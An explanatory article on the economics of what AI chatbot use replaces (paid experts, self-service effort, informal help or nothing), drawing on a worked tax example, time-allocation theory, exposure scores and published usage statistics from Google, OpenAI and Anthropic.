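# What AI use replaces: paid experts, people's own effort, help from friends, or nothing

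## Four things an AI answer can take the place of

When someone uses an AI system for a task, the answer replaces whatever would have happened if the system had not been available. Economists call that alternative the counterfactual. Much of the argument about AI and work depends on it, because it determines whether anyone lost paid work or saved time. The counterfactual is hard to observe. A conversation with a chatbot (a program such as ChatGPT that answers typed questions in ordinary language) leaves a record of the question and the answer, but usually not of what the person would have done otherwise.

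An AI answer usually takes the place of one of four things. The first is expert labour, which is work by a paid person with the relevant skill, such as an employee, a contractor or a doctor. The second is self-service effort, where the user searches the web, reads and works out the answer without pay. The third is informal help from a friend, a relative, a colleague or a stranger on a forum. In the fourth case, nobody would have done the task without AI, so the AI use is new activity. Public debate mostly assumes that AI replaces expert labour.

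### One tax question

Suppose a freelance illustrator in the United States works in one room of a rented flat and asks a chatbot whether part of the rent is deductible. The chatbot replies, correctly, that it can be, provided the illustrator uses the room regularly and only for business. The exchange takes five minutes. Finding the answer alone would have taken an hour. (These numbers are invented, and so are the ones that follow.)

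Perhaps the illustrator would have phoned a tax preparer, who would have talked for fifteen minutes and charged $50. Then the preparer loses that paid work, and the illustrator saves the fee and ten minutes. This shows up in official statistics, at least in principle. The fee would have counted towards gross domestic product (GDP), and if enough clients stop phoning, preparers' hours and jobs fall too.

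If the illustrator would otherwise have spent the hour reading the tax authority's website, the chatbot saves fifty-five minutes and no preparer loses anything. GDP leaves out unpaid work people do for themselves, so it barely changes, whether the illustrator spends the saved time drawing or sleeping.

Or the illustrator has a brother who keeps the books for a shop and would have explained the rule over the phone in twenty minutes. Asking a chatbot instead saves him those twenty minutes and saves the illustrator fifteen. Neither saving appears in the accounts, and neither does the loss of the phone call, if it was a loss. Some free tax help is more organised. The Tax Policy Center's *How People Choose Tax-Filing Methods* lists two American programmes, Volunteer Income Tax Assistance and Tax Counseling for the Elderly. A chatbot could draw visitors away from their sites without anyone losing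 a fee.

Finally, without the chatbot, the illustrator might never have thought to ask, and would have paid too much tax. Here the chatbot's answer takes no work from anyone and saves no time. The illustrator spends five minutes that would otherwise have gone on something else, and pays less tax. The tax authority's figures include one more deduction and slightly less revenue, but nothing in them links either to a chatbot.

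The transcript is the same in all four cases. The apparent time saving, which is the time the task would take a person unaided minus the time it takes with AI, is also the same, at fifty-five minutes. Only the illustrator who would have read the website actually saves that amount of time.

GovTech (2026) reported figures from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showing that tax queries in the first quarter of 2026 were about four times the level of a year earlier. A third concerned earnings and withholding, and 30% asked for help with filing forms or using tax software. People who ask for help with tax software are mostly doing their own taxes already, so probably few of them would otherwise have hired an accountant.

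The number of people involved is less clear. MoneyLion's *How AI Is Changing the Way Americans File Taxes* (2026) cites a study by the data firm Qlik in which 11% of people who had filed a return reported using a chatbot. In a survey by the software company Adobe (2026), adoption among workers was 26%.

*Major Life Events Prompt More Americans to Turn to Tax Preparers* (Bramwell, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US taxpayers in which 37% relied on a professional and the other 63% filed their own taxes. The survey ran online, so it probably overrepresents people who are comfortable filing online, and people who ask chatbots tax questions are not a random sample of taxpayers. Still, if anything like this split holds among those chatbot users, doing the work themselves is a common alternative to asking AI.

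Two further findings complicate that. TaxSlayer Pro's *Study*, the tax software company's own account of the same survey, reports that 53% of people who file their own taxes would consider hiring a preparer within two years. If a chatbot leads some of them to decide against it, preparers lose potential clients rather than current ones. Adobe found that 83% of prospective AI users planned to ask embarrassing questions that they were too nervous to ask a human adviser. Without AI, some of them would have used a search engine. Others presumably wouldn't have asked at all, so their questions are new activity.

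Survey questions can also be worded as if AI could only replace a paid expert. The Journal of Accountancy's *AI loses ground to pros* (2026) reported that 37% of respondents would consider trusting AI over hiring a tax professional, a smaller share than in 2025. Respondents who would otherwise do their own taxes couldn't indicate that in their answer.

### What people expect AI to replace

Most Americans expect AI to replace jobs in the economy as a whole. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults in which 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year before.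 Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, described a survey of more than 7,300 adults who on the whole expect AI to bring economic growth without employment.

Views elsewhere are similar but less settled. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) covered 37 countries. A median of 46% expected fewer jobs and 9% expected more, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). A quarter were not sure. South Korea and Australia were the most pessimistic, at 76%, while opinion in Nigeria was almost evenly split.

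People are much less worried about their own jobs. In a poll that Fortune (2026) covered, 18% of US workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their current job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) also reported a rise in such fears. Part of the gap must come from the time frame, since five years is much shorter than twenty. Another part may be that people know which of their own tasks AI has taken over but have to guess about everyone else's.

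None of these polls measures what AI use replaces today. Someone can expect heavy job losses by 2046 and still know that their own chatbot mostly saves them from searching the web. The uses people report are consistent with that. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey from February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots. Of these users, 86% searched for information with them, 51% used them for fun, 42% sought medical advice and 20% sought emotional support or advice. Among users in paid work, 63% used them for tasks at work. The most common use, searching for information, is something most people used to do themselves. It is harder to tell what a chatbot's medical advice replaces, since the alternative could be a doctor, a search engine, a relative or no advice at all.

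### Exposure scores and who was doing the task

Research on AI and jobs can encourage the same assumption through a measure called exposure, which estimates the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper led by a team at OpenAI. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The 2023 team started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation down into tasks. Human judges and a language model then rated a task as exposed if access to an AI tool would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. The team added up the tasks to score each occupation. By this measure, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

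The exposure score starts from a list of tasks that paid workers do, so every task on it is tied to a paid worker. O\*NET's entry for tax preparers includes interviewing clients about deductible expenses, so a chatbot that can handle the illustrator's question raises tax preparers' exposure, even if nearly everyone who asks such questions would otherwise have searched the web. The score was not designed to measure who did the task before, or whether anyone did. A reader who sees "tax preparers: highly exposed" will naturally picture a preparer losing clients.

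The score also doesn't measure use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) notes that the rating from *GPTs are GPTs* "is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI". The review *AI and jobs* (2025) says that exposure measures in general capture only the potential for adoption, and that they hold the link between tasks and technology fixed. If a firm reorganises and no longer needs a task, the task's score doesn't show what happens to the worker who did it.

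These limits matter more because researchers now use the scores to predict unemployment risk, even though different methods often produce contradictory conclusions (*Who Counts as Exposed?*, 2026). Lund and colleagues describe one attempt to repeat the 2023 rating with three newer AI models as the judges, in which average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

Even within paid work, how much people use AI can differ widely from how much they could use it. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the main tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they regularly did with AI. In a column on the results, republished by Equitable Growth (2026) under the same title, they report that some exposure scores, which estimate how much of the work AI could do, explain roughly half of the variation in use across occupations and tasks. But some predictions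 were far off. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI at a rate of 16.8%, compared with the 61% predicted from exposure, while laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it at a rate of 49%, about twice what was predicted. Fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by a majority of the people who perform them.

Task-level substitution, in which AI takes over a task that a paid worker used to do, need not end a job. Suppose ten tax preparers in an office each spend a tenth of their time on simple questions about deductions. If AI handles all of those questions, it frees the hours of one full-time preparer. The office might let someone go, take on more clients, or have everyone spend longer on the difficult returns. Which of these happens depends on how many more clients the office can get at the new price. A job can also disappear at an office that doesn't use AI, if clients ask chatbots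 their questions at home and stop coming.

### Where the categories run together

Real cases are rarely as clear-cut as the illustrator's, partly because people often don't know what they would have done without the AI. It is then best to treat the counterfactual as a set of probabilities. Suppose that out of 10,000 people with the illustrator's question, 2,000 would have phoned a preparer, 5,000 would have searched, 1,000 would have asked a relative and 2,000 would have dropped the question. On the invented timings above, preparers lose 500 hours of paid work. The people asking save 5,000 hours in total, after subtracting the five minutes spent by each person who would have dropped the question. The apparent time saving is almost 9,200 hours, and treating that figure as expert labour replaced would overstate the labour replaced by a factor of about eighteen.

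Assigning chances like these still assumes that a person would use only one of the alternatives, when people often use several in sequence. A man with a persistent cough might have searched the web on Monday and seen a doctor on Thursday. If he asks a chatbot instead, it replaces the search, and if the answer reassures him, it also postpones the doctor's appointment, perhaps for good. Asked in a survey what he would otherwise have done, he would probably answer "searched online", which is true but omits the appointment, the part that matters to his health.

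AI can also add to an expert's help without replacing it. Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* describes a filer who had AI build a spreadsheet of his finances, checked it and sent it to his accountant as usual. The accountant kept the client and got better paperwork than the year before. The AI replaced the client's own effort, and possibly some of the time the accountant would have spent organizing his records. Another man in the same article asked three chatbots how a California business tax applied to him. They disagreed, and he paid the highest of the amounts they suggested. He might otherwise have asked one accountant, but he is very unlikely to have hired three, so at least some of his AI use replaced nothing.

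Paid software is also hard to classify. According to the Tax Policy Center, most taxpayers use either a paid preparer or commercial software. Someone who switches from the software to a chatbot is still doing their own taxes, so the chatbot counts as replacing their own effort, even though a company has lost a sale.

Different kinds of evidence can answer different parts of the question. Usage records are samples of real conversations that a classifier sorts by topic or task. They show what people ask for, although Bick and colleagues find that they put too many chats into generic activities. The results also depend on whether the chats are sorted by the user's goal or the AI's action. *Working with AI* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, separates the two. When someone asks how to print a document, the goal is to operate office equipment and the action is to train someone to use it.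 The illustrator's question counts as doing one's own taxes if sorted by goal, but as tax advice if sorted by action. Surveys can ask people what they think they would have done without AI. Employment records show whether paid work shrank where AI spread, and counts of things like forum posts and court filings show which activities grew or declined. Randomised trials give AI to some people by lot and withhold it from others, to measure what difference it makes compared with whatever the second group has available instead.

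## How economic theory treats work that moves between firms, homes and nobody

Economists were trying to measure unpaid work long before chatbots existed. The National Research Council's *Home Production* (2005) describes a 1923 American study that valued housewives' work in 1909 at about 31% of market national income. Later official accounts left such work out, and mostly still do. Anyone who wants to add it back first has to decide which unpaid activities count as work, since cooking dinner and eating it are both unpaid and both happen at home.

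In 1934 the economist Margaret Reid proposed a test that economists still use. An activity is production if somebody else could do it on a person's behalf, and consumption if the person has to do it to get the benefit. Cooking, laundry, cleaning and home repairs pass this third-person test, so they count as household production, meaning unpaid work at home that people could in principle pay someone else to do. Sleeping, exercising and studying fail it, even though they are useful.

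Chatting with a bot to pass the time also fails the test, because it is consumption and no paid worker could have done it instead. The illustrator's tax question passes. A student's request for an explanation of a proof is a mixed case, because a tutor could have explained the proof but couldn't have learned it for the student. Passing the test shows only that an expert could have done the task, not that one would have, and exposure scores have the same limit.

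In *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, Wood (1997) objected that Reid's test makes the market the standard for judging activity outside the market. The objection matters for tasks that hardly anyone sells. A father who has a chatbot write a bedtime story about his daughter's stuffed rabbit could in theory have hired a writer, but there is no going rate for such a story.

Even when a going rate exists, an amateur's hour is usually worth less than a specialist's. The National Research Council recommends valuing unpaid time at the specialist's wage multiplied by a fraction, b, that reflects the amateur's relative productivity. For making toast, b is close to one. For plumbing, it may be close to zero, and it was arguably negative for a professor the council mentions, who got a drain snake stuck in his toilet and had to call a plumber. A chatbot can be thought of as raising b, by a lot for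 a question about tax rules and by much less for unblocking a toilet.

### What a task costs in money and time

Reid's test doesn't explain why one household cooks and another hires a cook. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, supplied the standard explanation. A theatre ticket has a price, but the evening has a value as well, because the theatregoer could have spent it earning money. Becker treated the household as a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its members' time to make the things it wants, such as a meal or a clean shirt. The full price of one such thing is

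p × b + w × t

where b now stands for the quantity of bought goods that go into it, p for their price, t for the hours it takes and w for the value of an hour. The household can spend, at these full prices, as much as it would have if its members did paid work all the time, plus any income from other sources.

The full price helps predict what a chatbot replaces. In the illustrator's case, a preparer charges $50 for a fifteen-minute call, the tax authority's website takes an hour to read, and the chatbot takes five minutes. Assuming all three answers are equally good, here are the full prices for two people whose time differs in value.

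| Value of an hour | Phoning the preparer | Reading the website | Asking the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $57.50 | $30.00 | $2.50 |
| $100 | $75.00 | $100.00 | $8.33 |

Without the chatbot, a person whose time is worth $30 an hour reads the website, and a person whose time is worth $100 an hour phones the preparer. People switch to the preparer when their time is worth about $67 an hour. If both people instead ask the chatbot the same question and get the same answer, it replaces the first person's own effort and the second person's use of a paid expert. Other things equal, AI should therefore replace paid expert work mainly when the experts' better-paid clients use it.

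Becker also noticed that work can become more efficient without the statistics showing it. Shaves were an important part of American barbers' sales in the 1920s, but by the 1950s barbers sold almost none. Men had bought safety and electric razors and shaved at home, which saved them the trip and the queue. Productivity in barbershops barely rose over the period, but Becker suspected that the productivity of all shaving, including at home, had risen about as much as that of most manufactured goods.

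### Work that leaves the statistics

*Do-it-yourself Digital* (Coyle, 2019) applied the barbershop argument to the internet. National accountants draw a production boundary around the activities that count towards GDP, and most services that households provide for themselves fall outside it. Coyle cites official UK estimates for 2014 of £1,817 billion for production inside the boundary and £1,019 billion for household and voluntary production outside it. For decades after the 1950s, work moved inside the boundary as more women took paid jobs and families bought more meals and childcare. Digital tools have started to move some work back outside it.

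Banking is Coyle's clearest example. The number of bank branches in the UK fell by 34% after 2003, and the share of adults who bank online rose from 30% in 2007 to 63% in 2017. Customers now make payments and set up standing orders on their own computers and phones. Over roughly the same period, productivity in the UK finance sector fell by about 18%. Those years also included the financial crisis, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall comes from work moving from banks to customers. Coyle presents the shift only as a partial explanation for weak productivity growth.

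Measured productivity can fall when people find a faster way of doing something. Suppose the preparers in a tax office spend 200 hours on short phone calls, which bring in $200 an hour, and 800 hours on complicated returns, which bring in $120 an hour. The office takes in $136 per hour worked. If every caller switches to a chatbot and the office cuts those 200 hours, it takes in $120 per hour. Its measured productivity falls by 12%, even though the preparers are as good at their work as before and the callers get their answers sooner.

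Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect AI to move more work between firms and homes. If a chatbot can tell patients accurately which symptoms need a doctor, recorded health care output may fall while patients do as well or better. To measure the full effect, statistical agencies would need to know how people spend their time, but the UK's time-use surveys are infrequent. Some researchers use household browsing records instead, as Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* does.

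### From worker to consumer

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks that AI will push much work out of the market in this way, and that people should worry about it. In the New York Times essay *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork*, Frey (2026) argues that AI is transferring labour "not from worker to machine, but from worker to consumer". His main precedent is laundry. In many nineteenth-century cities, even families who cooked and sewed for themselves paid somebody else to wash their clothes. Once they had running water, electricity, detergents and washing machines, they did the washing at home, and did more of it. Frey cites the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that standards rose: men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing, and children changed their clothes daily instead of weekly.

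Frey's other precedent is the bank teller, whose work customers now do themselves on their smartphones. In a later Financial Times column, summarised by AI Directory, he proposed asking whether customers still need a worker to do a job for them, rather than whether a machine can do it. For example, a homeowner whose boiler is losing pressure might ask a chatbot why and never call an engineer.

Frey and Coyle agree about where the work goes, but Frey expects the shift to raise measured productivity, while Coyle shows how it can lower it. Either can happen. A bank that closes its counters but keeps its charges earns the same income from fewer staff hours, so its productivity rises. The tax office loses the fee along with the hours, so the effect on its average productivity depends on whether the lost calls brought in more per hour than the remaining work.

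A more serious problem for Frey is that many people who ask a chatbot for help would never have paid an expert. He points out that about a quarter of Americans used AI to help with their taxes and that nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT messages have nothing to do with work. Many of those messages, he writes, concern matters that a professional "might once have weighed in on or handled". His argument depends on how often a professional would have done so. The laundress did wash most people's clothes, but most of the taxpayers in Bramwell's survey already filed their own returns, so a chatbot that helps them has not taken work from a professional.

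Frey concedes part of this. He describes a family who used the chatbot Claude to find duplicate charges and coding errors in a hospital bill, and got it reduced from $195,000 to under $33,000. He says they may have had no other access to that kind of help, and compares them to families for whom a cheap washing machine meant regular clean clothes. But he worries that the help is worse, because a chatbot answers the question the user types in, while a good accountant mentions the deduction the client has never heard of.

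The consultancy MPT Solutions made a different objection in *What Looks Like Busywork Is Mostly Rent*. It argued that people could always file their own taxes or dispute a medical bill, but paid intermediaries because doing it themselves was slow and inconvenient. AI removes most of that inconvenience, it said, so people take the work back. MPT Solutions accepts that work is moving from paid workers to consumers and denies only that consumers are worse off. In Becker's terms, that is a claim about full prices, and it is plausible for someone who replaces a $75 phone call with five minutes of typing. It is less convincing if the job takes an evening. Frey mentions the well-documented tendency to overlook the value of one's own time. People who do that will take on chores they would have been better off paying for or leaving undone.

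### Paid work for people with less training

Frey's account concerns experts and untrained customers, while the MIT economist David Autor is more interested in the workers in between. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) argued that expertise earns a high wage when a task requires it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median US controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380, because controllers need years of training. Autor thinks AI could guide workers with some training through decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and software engineers. He presents this as something society could achieve, not as a forecast.

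On this view, a task can move from an expert to someone else and still be paid work. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 for a will that is worth $500 to a client, who therefore goes without. If a legal assistant with an AI system can draft a sound one for $300, and the law allows it, the client buys it. The lawyer loses nothing, and the assistant gains $300 of new work. Clients who would have paid the lawyer may also switch to the assistant, in which case the lawyer loses their business.

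But the client could skip the assistant too and ask a chatbot at home. Autor answers that tools help people who already have the relevant training and can be dangerous to those who don't. A pneumatic nail gun, for example, saves a roofer time but may seriously injure a home hobbyist. His argument seems right for a complicated will, but it is much less persuasive for the question about the illustrator's rent, where an ordinary person can read the answer and act on it. So Autor and Frey could both be right, about different tasks. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, stress how hard it is to know which occupations will thrive.

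### The gain from one task

Whoever would have done the task, the benefit to the user follows from the same subtraction:

gain from AI = (value of the result with AI − its full cost) − (value of the best alternative − its full cost)

The full cost, as Becker defines it, is money plus time. The best alternative is whichever other option would have left the user best off. Doing nothing is always one of those options, with zero cost and zero value.

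Suppose a task takes four hours unaided and one hour with AI, and the user's time is worth $30 an hour. The task costs $120 unaided and $30 with AI, so AI appears to save three hours, or $90. If the result is worth $200, the user would have done the task even without AI, for a net benefit of $80. With AI the net benefit is $170, so the gain is $90, the same as the apparent saving.

If the result is worth only $50, a sensible user would not spend $120 of time to get it. Without AI the task would not happen, so the best alternative is worth zero. With AI, the user spends $30 to get a result worth $50. The true gain is $20, less than a quarter of the apparent $90 saving.

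A task whose result is worth between $30 and $120 is worth doing with AI but not without it, and the gain is the value of the result minus $30. The gain rises from nothing for a $30 result to $90 for a $120 result. If the values of such tasks are spread evenly over that range, the average gain is $45, half the apparent saving. Transport economists use the same reasoning to value the extra trips people make on a new road, and call it the rule of a half.

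The even spread of values is an assumption. People may mostly use cheap tools for tasks that are barely worth doing, and if the values lay between $30 and $60, the average gain would be $15, a sixth of the apparent saving. People also don't always decide sensibly. A user who ignores the value of time, as Frey thinks many do, will spend an hour on a result worth $10 and lose $20. With enough such tasks in a month, AI could leave somebody busier and worse off.

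People who end up busier are not necessarily worse off. Someone who used to spend four hours a month on one of these tasks and now spends five hours on five of them may be much better off. The National Research Council makes a similar point about microwave ovens, which cut the time it takes to make a meal but may also lead people to cook more meals at home.

Suppose the best alternative to AI is an expert who charges $100 and takes half an hour of the user's time, for a full cost of $115, and the result is worth $200 either way. The user gains $85 by switching to AI. The expert loses a $100 fee, which is more than the user gains, until other work fills the gap. If the expert would also have spotted a deduction that the chatbot misses, so that the AI result is worth only $100, the user ends up with $70, which is $15 less than with the expert, and may never discover the loss. Frey's essay begins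 with a small case of this kind. He found a rat in his garden and, instead of calling an exterminator, baited a cage trap on ChatGPT's advice, but the rat ignored it.

When AI replaces informal help, the user's gain doesn't include the effects on the helper. In the example of the illustrator's brother, a full account would add the time he saves and subtract whatever he and the illustrator would have got out of the call.

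### When cheaper service keeps experts employed

Experts can also use AI themselves, and how many of them have work then depends on how many more clients a lower price brings in. The labour an office needs is the number of clients multiplied by the hours each client takes. In the earlier example of an office with ten tax preparers, AI cut the hours each client takes by a tenth, so the office needs about 11% more clients to keep all ten fully busy.

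Whether the office gets them depends on how much its fee falls. If wages are its only cost and it passes on the whole saving, the fee falls by 10%, and each 1% off the fee has to bring in slightly more than 1% more clients. Economists call this ratio the price elasticity of demand. If wages are only 60% of costs, the fee falls by 6%, and each 1% off has to bring in almost 2% more clients. If the office keeps the saving as profit, the fee stays the same and new clients have no reason to come. Demand is most likely to respond strongly where many people want a service but can't afford it at the old price. These people also count against Frey's argument, because they had no expert to give up.

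American bank tellers are the usual example of how this can work. According to Marcellus, an investment firm that quotes an essay by the writer David Oks, a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a cash machine and $1.07 with a teller. Yet the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to figures from the University of Michigan's Ford School, because banks opened more branches as branches became cheaper to run. According to a line from Oks's essay quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, the average branch had over a third fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988, but cities had over 40% more branches, two changes that nearly cancel out when multiplied together.

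How much the cash machine contributed to this is open to dispute. Chace, in *The ATM automation meme*, argues that most of the new branches came after a 1994 law removed many of the restrictions on opening them across state lines. If so, the tellers owed their jobs largely to deregulation, and a profession that gets cheaper through AI can't count on a similar outside boost.

Bank tellers eventually lost their jobs too, as the title of Oks (2026), *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, suggests. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but banking apps gave customers less reason to visit them. Lower charges couldn't have saved the tellers' jobs, because Becker's full price includes the customer's time, and seeing a teller takes a trip and a wait in line even when the service is free.

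A tax preparer who competes with a chatbot over simple questions is in the same position. For a client whose time is worth $30 an hour, a fifteen-minute call costs $7.50 before any fee, while using the chatbot costs $2.50 in all. The call would cost more even if the preparer charged nothing, so keeping the client requires a better answer or something else the chatbot can't supply. Chatbots may also bring experts new clients. A tenant who had never thought to check, but learns from a chatbot that the landlord has kept a deposit unlawfully, may now need a lawyer.

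## Records of conversations with AI systems

Companies that run chatbots know what people ask for, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, all publish statistics on it. But chatbot companies can't observe how often their users would otherwise have gone to a professional.

### How a conversation becomes a statistic

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) sorts about 14.7 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026. One of them could have been the illustrator's question about deducting part of the rent.

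The researchers first drew about five million interactions from each of three products: the Gemini app (a chatbot), AI Mode (a chat-style version of Google Search) and the Gemini API (which lets other software send requests to the model). They left out very short queries, queries from Google's own staff and requests that got no answer. Automatic filters then removed contact details and financial and health information, and random identifiers replaced the ones in Google's logs.

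Next, a Gemini model read what remained and marked each conversation as work or non-work. Work meant a task done as part of a job, so looking for a job and studying for an exam counted as non-work. The model wrote a short summary of each conversation, and the system discarded the full text.

A clustering program turned each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings had similar lists. It linked each summary to others with similar lists and merged the most similar ones, step by step, into clusters. The illustrator's question might have ended up with two dozen others about home offices. The researchers dropped every cluster with fewer than ten users, so rare requests don't appear in the results. That left 550,407 clusters, with an average of about 27 interactions each.

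Finally, a model matched each cluster to an official list, starting from the broadest headings and working down. It matched work clusters to the 18,797 tasks in O\*NET, the database behind the exposure scores. It matched non-work clusters to the 17 broad and 456 narrow categories of activity in the American Time Use Survey, in which a sample of Americans report everything they did in one day. Because the three Google products differ in size, the researchers weighted the results to match each product's real traffic.

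The work label strongly affects how a question like the illustrator's is classified. A freelancer's rent is both a business expense and a household bill, so the model could reasonably label the question as work or non-work. A work label would probably place it among the tasks of accountants or tax preparers, while a non-work label would place it under something like household management.

OpenAI has a simpler method for ChatGPT. Each month it samples 100,000 messages, removes identifying details and has a model answer fixed questions about each one, such as whether it is likely to be part of the user's work. The instructions use rewriting a complaint to human resources as an example of work and asking whether ice reduces pimples as an example of non-work. No researcher reads the messages, and OpenAI adds a little random noise to the published counts so that nobody can trace them to a particular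 message. Anthropic (2026) likewise has Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, including whether their purpose was work, education or personal use.

To measure how often these classifiers make mistakes, Iscenko and colleagues ran the whole process on model-written conversations whose correct labels they knew. The process distinguished work from non-work 93.7% of the time and chose the right broad category of daily activity for 73% of clusters, but it picked the right O\*NET task for only 23%. Many of the narrow categories overlap so much that a wrong choice matters little. For example, building a nest box with a ten-year-old is one activity if the child is the user's own and another if he is a visiting nephew. Three human raters judged 86% of the task labels reasonable in a sample of real clusters. The broad figures are therefore fairly reliable, but a count for any single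 task could be very inaccurate.

### Mostly outside work

In the Gemini app and AI Mode, 86.5% of conversations took place outside work. Misclassification can't account for a majority that large. The model mislabelled 6.3% of conversations in the test, and even if every error had been a work conversation marked as personal, the same error rate would put the true share of work conversations at only about 15%, rather than 13.5%.

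Leisure made up 26.4% of all conversations and education 20.7%, followed by household activities (11%), personal care (9%), consumer purchases (5.2%) and professional and personal care services (4.8%). Much of this, including most of the leisure and education, fails Reid's third-person test. But the household, purchasing and services categories, which largely pass it, add up to 21%, more than the share for work. Education's share is even larger in poorer countries, where many students presumably can't afford a tutor, so their alternative was to study alone or give up on the problem.

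The 86.5% figure is based on whether the person asking was at work, so it can include AI use that takes work away from experts. Frey's homeowner with the faulty boiler is off duty, but an engineer still loses work when the homeowner doesn't call one.

People who use Gemini for work rarely hand over a whole task. A model sorted the clusters of work conversations into five kinds: doing a task from start to finish, drafting part of it, reviewing something, helping with ideas, and supplying information. Non-routine cognitive work, such as creative design, makes up about 65% of work use, and less than 10% of those conversations were start-to-finish automation. The share was over a quarter for routine cognitive work, which follows rules that someone could write down.

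Anthropic's figures for automation are much higher than Google's. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that just over half of conversations on Claude's consumer service were augmentation, in which the user learns, gets feedback or works through a task with Claude. Most of the rest were automation, which also dominated requests through Anthropic's API. Part of the gap comes from the companies' definitions. If a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, Anthropic counts the conversation as automated, but Google would probably classify it as reviewing.

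How much of a task AI does is a poor guide to whose work it replaces. Iscenko and colleagues found over ten thousand conversations about testing, rewiring and inspecting vehicles, which they matched to the work of car mechanics. For manual tasks like these, users almost always want information. The mechanic still does the repair, but the answer may replace a question to a more experienced colleague. A shop owner who has AI translate a whole leaflet has automated the task completely, but might otherwise have printed it only in English.

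Workers also ask for help with tasks from other occupations. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 16.8% of work messages to ChatGPT concerned tasks that historically belong to another occupation. Among messages about occupation-specific tasks, the share was 43.5%. Some of these users would otherwise have passed the task to a colleague or paid someone to do it, and others would have left it undone.

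Iscenko and colleagues also report that people use AI for 21% of the tasks in the median occupation. That median excludes the 29% of occupations with no use, which include fast food cooks and police patrol officers. A task counts once 25 people anywhere in the world use Gemini for it within the sample, so an occupation could score 21% even if almost none of its members used Gemini. A larger sample would raise the figure, because more tasks would reach 25 users. The figure measures how many kinds of task somebody uses AI for, and the researchers are right to call the use broad but shallow.

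### Questions about government, and when people ask them

Iscenko and colleagues also compared what Americans ask about with how they spend their days. For each activity, they divided its share of non-work conversations by its share of people's waking hours outside work.

Suppose a group of people spends 1 of 1,000 such hours dealing with government offices and 80 eating. Of their 1,000 conversations with AI, 20 are about government and 4 are about eating. Government accounts for 0.1% of the time and 2% of the conversations, so the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of time is 20. Eating accounts for 8% of the time and 0.4% of the conversations, so its ratio is 1/20.

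The share of conversations about government services and civic obligations was almost 20 times the share of time people spent on them. The ratio was over 7 for professional and personal care services, 5.8 for education and nearly 3 for consumer purchases. For eating and drinking, the share of conversations was about one-eighteenth of the share of time.

The researchers think people turn to AI for "high-friction" tasks, which involve forms, procedures and waiting. In Becker's terms, the full price of these tasks is mostly time, so a quick answer lowers it a lot. That is plausible, but any activity that raises many questions and fills few hours will have a high ratio, even if AI replaces nothing. A question about a visa and a question about a film each take a minute to type, but the film lasts two hours and the visit to the visa office happens once in several years.

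The sample's dates probably raised the ratio for government too. The time-use figures are averages over a whole year, but the conversations come from two weeks that included the US tax deadline, and paying taxes, fines and fees was one of the largest topics under government.

Just under half of the conversations on medical, legal, financial and government matters took place in the evening, at night or at the weekend, when most offices are shut. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that AI is in effect keeping these offices open around the clock. But the hours outside nine to five on weekdays make up 76% of the week, or 64% of the waking week for someone who sleeps eight hours a night, so people ask these questions more often per hour while the offices are open. An illustrator who asks about the rent at eleven at night can't phone a tax preparer then, but could search the web or wait until morning.

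### ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT's records also show mostly personal use. In 2025 the economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, published a study whose main sample held about 1.1 million conversations. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* puts the total across all the study's samples at 1.5 million. Gizmodo reported that the share of messages related to work fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. The number of work messages still more than tripled over that period, while non-work messages increased about eightfold, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Practical guidance and writing each accounted for about 28% of requests, and seeking information for 21%.

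OpenAI has updated these figures several times since. The work share on consumer accounts kept falling until December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes the balance between work and non-work use in the first quarter as in line with past trends. Iscenko and colleagues put the non-work share in OpenAI's newer data at about 69%, but the earlier 73% came from a different sample, so the lower figure doesn't show that the trend reversed.

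Google's 86.5% may be higher partly because Google counts conversations and OpenAI counts messages. If someone sends ten messages to polish one work email and asks nine personal questions in separate chats, work accounts for 53% of their messages but only 10% of their conversations. Google did find that work conversations run longer. Its figure also includes AI Mode, which people reach through a search engine they already use for everyday questions.

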